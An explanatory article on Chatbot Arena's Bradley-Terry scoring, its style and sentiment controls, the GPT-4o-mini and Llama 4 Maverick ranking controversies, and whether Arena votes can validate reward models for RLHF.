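# Style, formatting and sampling distortions in Chatbot Arena rankings, and what they mean for validating reward models

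## How Arena votes become a score

Arena is a public website where people compare AI language models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The company behind the site uses these votes to compute a score for every model and publishes a ranking, which AI developers often cite. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later went by LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

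Developers can also use Arena scores to compare reward models. A reward model scores answers roughly as people would, and developers train many language models against one. One proposal for telling good reward models from bad ones is to train a language model against each candidate and let Arena's voters judge the results. Whether this works depends on how votes become scores, and on how much factors other than answer quality (length, formatting, tone, the rules for adding and removing models) affect the votes or scores.

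### From prompt to vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, calls each comparison a battle. The site draws two models and hides their names. The user writes any prompt, since Arena presets none, and reads the two answers side by side. The user can then vote for one of them, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until one model seems better. The designers asked for a choice between two answers because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale.

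Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if the user already knows which models are which, and the site draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out votes from conversations that revealed the name of a model or its maker. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, another filter has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

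### The Bradley-Terry fit

A plain win rate would make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives each model one number, a strength β, and predicts the result of a battle from the difference between two strengths:

P(left model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right))

Put another way, the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that the left model wins. Equal strengths give even odds.

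Arena estimates the strengths with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The data form a table with one row per battle and one column per model. In each row, the model on the left gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and every other model gets 0. If there are only three models, A, B and C, a battle with A on the left and C on the right becomes the row (+1, 0, −1), and the outcome is 1 if A wins and 0 if C wins. The regression then finds the strengths that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

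With two models, one can calculate the fit by hand. If A beats B in 640 of 1,000 votes, the odds are 640 to 360, and the fitted difference in strength is ln(640/360), or about 0.575. With more models, the strengths have to fit all the pairings at once, so A's score depends on B's record against C as well as on A's own battles. Predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, and the zero point has to be set by convention.

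Arena then converts the strengths to Arena scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Those odds equal ln 10, or about 2.303, in natural log-odds, so one unit of log-odds is worth 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. That is correct for base-10 logarithms, but strengths in natural logarithms need a factor of about 174 instead of 400. The 0.575 in the example becomes about 100 points.

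A lead in points can be converted into an expected share of votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) of its decisive votes, or about 64%. A 10-point lead gives about 51.4%. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Under that rule, the 51.4% is wins plus half the ties, so if a fifth of battles are ties, the model wins about 51.8% of decisive votes.

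Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification, since no model is equally good at everything. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. The gap between two Arena scores is therefore a kind of average over the prompts users submit, and a different set of prompts would produce a different gap between the same two models.

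The regression can also include columns that do not represent models. To adjust for style, Arena adds columns for measured features of the answers, such as length. It took a similar approach in May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles that had started as direct chats with one model. A tenth of direct chats had been turning into such battles. According to the changelog, these votes favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena gave each bias its own column so that the regression would estimate it separately instead of crediting it to the models. Arena also reweights battles to make up for unequal sampling.

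### Why people still call it Elo

Arena launched with the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was, scaled by a constant K. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) uses notebook code from Arena that sets K to 4. At that setting, beating an equal opponent earns 2 points, and beating an opponent rated 400 points higher earns about 3.6.

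This rule gives recent games more weight than old ones, which makes sense for chess players because their skill changes over time. It is a poor fit for language models, most of which do not change after release. LMSYS also had the complete record of battles, so it did not need to update ratings game by game. The early ratings were so unstable that the group began shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and computing Elo ratings for each. In December 2023 it replaced the update rule with a Bradley-Terry fit, in which the order of the votes makes no difference.

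The 400-point scale and the formula that turns a rating gap into a chance of winning stayed the same, so the numbers looked much as before and people kept using the old name.

### The top of the ranking in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. The platform has many other leaderboards, and in *$100M in eight months* Angelopoulos reported a platform-wide total of more than 82 million votes in mid-2026, with over ten million visitors a month.

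The ten highest text models lay between 1,527 and 1,501, a spread of 26 points. At that distance the first should beat the tenth in about 53.7% of decisive votes. For the week that followed, a Chinese technology site published the same ten scores with their confidence intervals and vote counts, in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026):

| Model | Arena score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | ±10 | 4,255 |
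| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | ±5 | 28,856 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 | ±8 | 5,611 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 | ±6 | 17,102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | ±6 | 18,959 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 | ±4 | 45,277 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | ±3 | 84,109 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | ±8 | 5,842 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | ±5 | 22,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 | ±4 | 64,030 |

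Many of these intervals overlap, so Arena calculates a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. Taking the rounded figures at face value, Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2, listed eighth, could rank as high as third.

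The width of an interval depends mostly on the number of votes. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's log-odds is roughly 2/√n. Gemini 4 Carbon has 4,255 votes, so its standard error is about 0.031, or 5.3 points, and its 95% interval is about ±10, which matches the table. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to join the board under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. With exactly 1,000 votes, the interval would be about ±22, and its full width would exceed the score gap between first and tenth place.

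### Reward models, and votes as a test of them

After its first round of training, a language model can continue text, but it does not reliably give the answer that a person asking a question would want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards such answers. People first compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They adjust the reward model until the difference between the numbers for two answers predicts the odds that a person prefers one to the other, usually using the Bradley-Terry formula, as Arena does. But Arena estimates one number for each language model, whereas a reward model computes one for each answer, including answers that no person has rated.

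In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here the actions are words, so the language model is the policy, and after this stage it is called the trained policy.

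A fault in the reward model can thus become a fault in the policy. Arena puts the cost of such training at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so developers would like to know beforehand how good their reward model is. One inexpensive check is to hold back some of the human comparisons and count how often the reward model picks the answer that people picked. But the held-back answers come from existing models, while a policy in training drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers may lose little accuracy on the held-back comparisons, even though a policy trained against it may end up writing at length every time.

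One idea is therefore to judge reward models by the policies they produce, which tests them at the job they were built for. Suppose a developer has three reward models. The developer trains three copies of one language model with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of training, so that only the reward model differs. The three trained policies go into Arena, people vote, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives each policy a score. The developer concludes that the reward model behind the highest-scoring policy is the best. Researchers at Arena ran an experiment on this plan as part of a project called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

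The developer observes only a score. From the score they have to infer how people voted, and from the votes how good the reward model is.

The second of those steps works only if votes track what the reward model was meant to capture. They do so by definition if the aim was only to please Arena's users, but whether they track correctness or safety is an open empirical question. The founding paper has some early evidence on correctness. Chiang and colleagues took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers blind and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes a battle. The crowd agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pairing and 90% on the other. But the crowd gave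 GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead over Llama-2-13b than the experts did. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the time by the crowd's votes and 86.9% and 89.4% by the two experts', which translates to a lead of roughly 254 points on the Arena scale for the crowd and 329 to 370 for the experts. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap in agreement to users making mistakes or missing factual errors. On this evidence, Arena's votes would understate the merit of a reward model that had taught its policy to get facts right. The study did not assess safety.

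The step from score to votes requires scores to reflect the votes fairly. Two policies that people like equally should get the same score, within the confidence interval. They may not if one developer tests several versions and publishes only the best result, or if the policies face different opponents or users. More votes will not fix this, because they only narrow the interval around the score the procedure produces.

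In 2023, LMSYS split its single GPT-4 entry into the March and June versions and found the March version 49 points ahead. Users might have preferred it, but it had left Arena in the summer and so had never faced the models added afterwards. The users or their prompts might also have changed since then. LMSYS could not tell from the existing votes which explanation was right, so it put the March version back into battles, including some directly against the June version. After about 1,000 new votes, the March version was still doing well.

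## Length and markdown: GPT-4o-mini and the first style control

In the summer of 2024, LMSYS had another result that many people found hard to believe. Early votes put GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap new model from OpenAI, near the top of the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model, did worse than its users would have expected. LMSYS responded with a thread explaining the result and a demo in which anyone could read GPT-4o-mini's existing battles, rather than collecting new ones as it had for the two GPT-4 versions.

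Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes a reading of GPT-4o-mini's Arena battles, mainly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had a recognizable style, with lists and many line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. The article gives examples of both habits but no counts, so it is unclear how many votes either one moved.

It matters which of the two explanations is right. A user who asks a harmless question and gets a refusal has a good reason to vote for the other model, and a ranking should reflect that. Lists and line breaks are harder to judge because they can make a good answer easier to use but can also make a mediocre one look organized.

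Interconnects took the episode as a sign that the overall ranking reflected style and willingness to comply more than ability on the hardest tasks. It predicted that Arena would soon make a mix of hard prompts, math and coding the default view. LMSYS instead kept the same prompts and changed the regression.

### Four columns for style

LMSYS introduced style control in *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang. The method adds four style variables to the Bradley-Terry fit.

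The idea for style control came from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model chooses between answers in place of a person. Such judges tend to favor long answers, and Dubois and colleagues had corrected for this by including length in a regression. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French arena, describes style control as applying that correction to the Bradley-Terry model.

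For each battle, LMSYS counts the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), markdown headers, markdown lists and bold passages in each answer. Models use markdown, a light markup, to format text. A line that starts with a hash sign becomes a heading on the voter's screen, and words between double asterisks become bold.

The two counts then become a relative difference. For a feature that comes to f_A in answer A and f_B in answer B, it is

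(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

The token gap is divided by the sum because the same gap can be trivial or large, depending on the length of the answers. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the gap is 20 and the sum is 1,020, so the relative difference is about 0.02, which hardly any reader would notice. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20, but the sum is only 60, so the relative difference is 0.33. A plain difference would treat these two battles alike. So would the AlpacaEval formula, which divides the gap by its standard deviation across all comparisons and then applies a hyperbolic tangent to keep the result between −1 and 1. With a standard deviation of 200 tokens, both pairs would come out at about 0.10.

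The ratio works less well for markdown, where counts are small and often zero. Under the published formula, an answer with one bold phrase gets the maximum score of 1 against an answer with none, and so does an answer with thirty. If neither answer has bold text, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the code has to fill in some value. The three markdown features are therefore better at showing which answer had more formatting than how much more it had.

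Finally, LMSYS rescales each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation of that feature across the battles. Otherwise nobody could compare the coefficients, since a relative difference of 0.3 might be ordinary for length and unusual for headers. With the four rescaled differences written as z₁ to z₄, the predicted chance of a win becomes

P(left model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

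The βs are the models' strengths, as before. Each γ is a style coefficient, the change in the log-odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one style feature. The same four γs apply to every battle, regardless of the models or the prompt. The regression estimates the βs and γs together, and sorting the models by these βs gives the adjusted ranking. The raw ranking comes from fitting the same regression without the style columns.

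An invented example shows what the joint fit does. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In 900 of them A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and A wins 528. In the other 100 A's answer is one standard deviation shorter, and A wins 46. A therefore wins 574 battles in total, a raw lead of about 52 points. In log-odds, A's record is 0.350 when its answer is longer and −0.160 when it is shorter. Under the formula, 0.350 is A's lead in strength plus γ, and −0.160 is that lead minus γ. Solving the two equations gives a lead of 0.095 (about 16 points) and a γ of 0.255 (about 44 points), so answer length accounts for about two-thirds of A's raw lead.

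From these votes alone, we can separate A's strength from the effect of length only because A wrote less in 100 of the battles. If A had written more every time, we would have one equation for two unknowns. In Arena's data, battles between other models also help, because all battles are used to estimate the same length coefficient. But this assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model.

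In *RSI Arena* (2026), which builds its own ranking on Arena's method, a 100-point lead in the adjusted ranking still means 64% of the votes, as a raw lead does, but only when the two answers do not differ in style. LMSYS hoped that the adjusted strengths would come closer to a model's intrinsic ability. *What Wins a Vote?* more cautiously treats them as the preference that remains after the fit accounts for the measured features, not as pure skill.

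### What length was worth

The coefficients that LMSYS published appear below with a conversion to points on the Arena scale.

| Feature | All four in the fit | In points | Markdown only | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | 19 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | 8 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | 10 |

The conversion assumes that the coefficients are natural log-odds, worth 174 points per unit. LMSYS did not state the unit, but its formula uses the ordinary logistic function, which implies natural log-odds. If the coefficients were in the base-10 units that Arena multiplies by 400, length would be worth about 100 points. Under natural log-odds, which give the lower estimate, a model that writes one standard deviation more than an equally strong opponent, with the same amount of formatting, should win 56% of decisive votes.

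Forty-three points is large compared with the gaps between leading models. In November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth. The gap was wider in 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the code behind the current leaderboards, includes a sample ranking from votes released that July. Without style control, its top ten ranged from 1,124 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,061 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a spread of 63 points. If the 2024 coefficient still held, a model whose answers averaged half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would gain about 22 points in the raw ranking. Two policies that answer equally well could differ by that much just because one was trained with a reward model that favored longer answers.

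LMSYS did not publish the standard deviations, so readers cannot calculate how many points an extra hundred tokens adds. Suppose, for illustration, that the relative difference in length has a standard deviation of 0.3. An answer twice as long as its rival has a relative difference of 0.33 and would gain about 48 points. For the answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the longer one would gain about 3.

The markdown coefficients depend heavily on whether the fit includes length. Adding length reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, the one for headers by almost half, and the one for bold text by about two-thirds. The length coefficient changes little when markdown is added, falling from 0.267 to 0.249. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so a fit without length attributes part of its effect to formatting. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and markdown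 a distant second.

Liu (2026) found something similar in 140,000 battles that Arena released in 2025. Liu's regression used eleven features of the text, including word count, bold text, bullet points and the number of paragraphs. Word count was by far the best predictor of a win. Controlling for the other features, responses with more bullet points won slightly less often.

### Which models moved

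LMSYS reported the effect on the leaderboard in ranks rather than points. It fitted the adjusted ranking once with length alone, once with the three markdown features, and once with all four.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
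| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

At the time, models could share a rank if their confidence intervals overlapped. Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. When the fit included all four style features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth and GPT-4o-mini dropped to eleventh. Grok-2-mini, xAI's small model, fell twelve places, and Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model, climbed six.

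These are changes in rank, and the loss in points may be small. Where many models have similar scores, a model can drop several ranks by losing a few points, or because others rise. LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B in the post's headline results as one of the models that rise substantially, but in the post's own table it stays in sixth place in the overall ranking when all four features are controlled for.

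Comparing the three fits gives some idea of which feature affected each model's rank. For GPT-4o-mini, markdown seems to have mattered more than length. It drops two places after adjusting for length and five after adjusting for markdown, the same drop as after adjusting for everything. This agrees with the lists that Interconnects had noticed. Grok-2-mini drops nine places under either adjustment, so its answers were probably both longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. Claude 3 Opus rises two places after adjusting for length and eight after adjusting for markdown.

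The markdown-only fit exaggerates the effect of markdown, though, because its coefficients include some of the effect of length. It raises a model that is one standard deviation below its opponents on lists, headers and bold text by about 37 points, while in the full fit the same three features are worth only 13. This may be why Claude 3 Opus rises to eighth in the markdown-only fit but ends up tenth in the full one. If its answers were plain but not especially short, the markdown-only fit would have raised its score as if they were both. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B follow the same pattern. The May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro gains two places from the length adjustment, loses three from the markdown adjustment and stays where it was with both, as expected for a model with fairly short, heavily formatted answers.

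LMSYS also applied style control to hard prompts, a category that an automatic classifier selects. By late 2025, the category included about a third of all prompts, according to Arena. Controlling for both length and markdown moved GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, Llama 3.1 405B from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a shared first place. Controlling for only length or only markdown moved GPT-4o-mini to seventh.

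Before any adjustment, GPT-4o-mini ranked fourth on hard prompts, compared with sixth overall. If it had owed its position to easy questions, it should have ranked lower on hard ones. Some of the difference may come from the smaller number of votes on hard prompts, which widens the confidence intervals and lets more models share the high ranks. Still, the switch to harder prompts that Interconnects expected would not have removed the anomaly. Interconnects suspected that the classifier picked prompts that look hard rather than prompts that are hard for current models.

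Even after style control, GPT-4o-mini was only one place behind Claude 3 Opus in the overall ranking. It may have been good at answering what Arena's visitors ask, or something outside the four features may still have been helping it. LMSYS mentioned words typical of refusals as a possible additional feature but did not include them. The four features also don't count line breaks, and paragraph structure was one of the better predictors in Liu's data after word count.

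### When the longer answer is also the better one

LMSYS acknowledged the method's main weakness, which is that the data are observational. Nobody assigned the answers their length, so length may correlate with other things that voters like. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. When such an answer wins, the win raises the length coefficient, and models that write at length for good reasons lose points.

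The columns for the models partly separate the effect of length from that of quality. If a strong model writes long answers to everything, its wins can be attributed to its overall strength. But a model may also write more on the questions it knows most about, and the model columns can't separate the two effects when length and quality vary together from one answer to the next.

Refusals probably push in the same direction. A refusal is usually short and has no headings or lists. If users vote against it because it did not help them, the regression still counts the vote as a loss for the shorter answer. Some of the 43 points for length may therefore come from users preferring an answer to a refusal.

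Liu looked for signs that length stands in for quality. A regression using only the eleven text features, with no information about which models had written the answers, ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, that figure dropped to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14.

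On that evidence, most of the apparent advantage of long answers in Liu's full data came from better models writing more. It is weaker evidence against the 0.249 from LMSYS, because that fit already had a column for every model. An accuracy of 58.5% is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, since style still often predicts the wrong winner. Liu adds that style predicted these close battles better than the models' overall win rates, which were right only 53% of the time. But the win rates could hardly have done much better, because the battles were chosen for having nearly equal win rates.

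*SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives another reason not to read style coefficients as causes. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and collects votes inside its own chat application. Scale AI fitted a Bradley-Terry model with style columns much like LMSYS's, but used plain differences instead of relative ones. Its users also favored long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the fit was missing some other cause. Either explanation could also apply to length.

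The case for adjusting for style is stronger when a difference in style has little to do with what a model knows. OpenAI's o3 often sent its answers to Scale AI's application without markdown, so users saw plain text next to formatted answers from rivals. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, but it is much harder to say whether that model lost credit for padding or for useful detail.

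A randomized trial could separate the two. Each voter would see either a short or a long version of the same answer, chosen at random, with the same content. In 2024 LMSYS said it was looking forward to running randomized trials on length and markdown. That autumn, in the Latent Space podcast interview *In the Arena*, Angelopoulos and Chiang still hoped to learn about causal methods from colleagues at Berkeley. They also said that adding a length column removes the effect of length only under certain conditions that can't always be verified. In April 2025, when the team extended style control to emoji and tone, Arena again described the analysis as observational. Its changelog lists no such trial between July 2025 and October 2026, and Arena does not seem to have published one elsewhere.

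### From an option to the default view

At first, users had to select the adjusted ranking to see it. A Latent Space host had expected it to become the default immediately, because length seemed the most obvious thing to control for. The Arena researchers said they were still considering this, but that changing the default would introduce their own opinion, and they saw no reason why theirs should be the one that counted. They suggested that the community could perhaps vote on it, and someone in the conversation replied that having no opinion is also an opinion.

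That reply is hard to answer, since a raw ranking also reflects a choice to let length and formatting count in full. Which choice is right depends on what the reader wants to know. In the same interview, the Arena researchers pointed out that the method could also adjust for a model's price or number of parameters, to show which models do well for their price or size. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may want the raw ranking, because they will be reading the answers with all their headings and lists, but the adjusted ranking is more useful for judging which model is better at the task itself.

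For a while the board listed both the raw rank and the rank under style control. A copy from early 2025 on Hugging Face has a column for each, with Grok 3 first in one and third in the other. The adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Arena's changelog begins in July 2025, too late to record the switch. The redesigned website officially went live on May 27, according to a later data release (LMArena, 2025). When LMArena announced the new site, it presented style control as one of several features and did not mention a change of default.

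Style control did not become the default on every board. In August 2025 Arena returned its leaderboard for models with web search to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because response style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. *RSI Arena* points out that answers built on search results and citations look different. Style may also matter less for code. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked models by programmers' choices between code completions, and the tiers of models barely changed when it added completion length and the delay before the completion appeared to the fit. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

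The text ranking now uses the style columns together with two columns that Arena added in May 2026 for battles that began as direct chats. *RSI Arena* follows Arena's style control, using the same four features as in 2024 and counting them over every turn of the conversation. LMArena's released package includes the style extension and an example of its use, so outsiders can fit both rankings from the published votes.

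The style coefficients are estimated together with the model scores, so they can change each time someone refits the ranking on new votes. The length coefficient of 0.249 reflects the voters and models of 2024. *RSI Arena* estimated new coefficients for its own ranking from its own votes, separately for each stage of the study, instead of reusing that number.

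## Tone: Llama 4 Maverick and sentiment control

In April 2025, a month before the style-controlled ranking became the default view, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena. Its answers were long, full of bold text, cheerful and chatty. Style control could measure the length and bold text, but it had no variable for tone.

### Two versions of one model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on Saturday, 5 April 2025. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's performance for the price and cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score placed the chat version above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

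The experimental version differed from the model that people could download. Arena listed it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and researchers found fine print in Meta's documentation describing it as "optimized for conversationality". According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many users had noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended instructions. Interconnects called the Arena results fake and criticized Meta for not releasing the model behind them. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

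Arena replied within three days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, it wrote that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expects from model providers, and that Meta should have been more open about customizing the model for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and added the downloadable version to the site.

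By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the end of the month Dwarkesh Patel put it at 35th in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview with Meta's chief executive.

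Thirty places may be a smaller difference in points than it sounds, since The Decoder described the gaps between models as often marginal. The downloadable Maverick was also not a weak model by other measures. It scored 49 on an index of seven automatic tests compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arena's voters did not rate Claude 3.7 Sonnet very highly either, ranking it below the older Qwen 2.5.

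### What the experimental version wrote

The published battles let outsiders see what voters had liked, though none of the three accounts cited here gives counts. The Decoder found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers, often with emoji. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter commented that nearly every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who had gone through the battles was baffled that users kept choosing answers that were too long and often wrong.

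Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide counts in *Feedback Forensics*, which presents a toolkit for measuring how models answer. They had the downloadable Maverick answer the prompts from the published battles, then paired each new answer with the experimental version's Arena answer. An AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the answer in each pair that showed more of a given trait, or chose both or neither.

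Findeis and colleagues summarize the picks in a number they call strength. It is the product of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and the share of pairs in which the annotator picked a single answer. Since they set chance agreement at one half, the product simplifies to

strength = (pairs where the experimental version shows more of the trait − pairs where the downloadable version does) / all pairs

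| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More active engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Stricter adherence to the requested format | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of the pairs. It was also more enthusiastic in at least 95%. These figures measure how often the two versions differed but not by how much, since an answer with one extra exclamation mark counts the same as one with twenty.

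The annotator is a language model, and two of the paper's authors checked its judgments. The values are so close to 1, though, that a modest error rate would not change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that nobody voted on these pairs, so they show how the two versions differ but not which differences won votes.

Findeis and colleagues also applied the toolkit to 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, this time comparing the annotator's picks with the users' votes. Voters most favored structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). They tended to reject answers that were concise, evasive or open about their limitations. So the year before, voters already favored length and formatting, two of the clearest differences between the Mavericks. An enthusiastic tone was not among the five most favored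 traits.

### Meta's account

Meta disclosed part of this from the start. Its launch post attributed the score to an experimental chat version, and the name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". Readers could easily miss the disclosure in the post because the same sentence advertised the downloadable model. The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, told the site that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants", and that this chat version "also performs well on LMArena".

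A second, more serious accusation was that Meta had trained the Llama 4 models on benchmark test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to services that had not yet set up the models properly, and expected this to take several days to fix.

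Faulty setups may have hurt the downloadable version in its first days, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not mention them when Patel brought up its Arena rank three weeks later. He said that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

Zuckerberg also argued that a high Arena score was the wrong goal. He said that Arena's prompts often differ from what ordinary people ask in a product, and that optimizing too much for such rankings had "led us astray" and had not produced the best feedback or the most usage in Meta AI, the company's assistant. If he is right, a reward model that helps a policy win Arena votes could make it less useful to its intended users. He gave no figures, and he had a reason to play down the ranking because Meta's model was 35th.

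In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The second remark fits the Maverick case. It does not contradict Al-Dahle, who had denied training on test questions but had not denied entering different models in different tests.

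### Adding tone to the regression

Later in April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to cover tone. They had noticed that recent models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and wanted to know whether this improved the newer models' rankings. Their method, sentiment control, keeps the four columns for length and markdown and adds an emoji count and a label for the answer's tone.

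Tone can't be counted like emoji, so Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier version of the model that Findeis and colleagues later used, as a judge. It read the whole conversation and gave the chatbot's side one of five labels: "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic, excited or very cheerful), "positive" (friendly and supportive), "neutral" (calm and factual), "negative" (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) or "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). They instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic, so that a kind answer about a funeral could still count as positive.

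Chen and colleagues fitted the regression once with all the features and once with only tone and emoji. The coefficients below are converted at 174 points per unit, as before.

| Feature | All features | In points | Tone and emoji only | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 5 | 0.0419 | 7 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 3 | 0.0262 | 5 |
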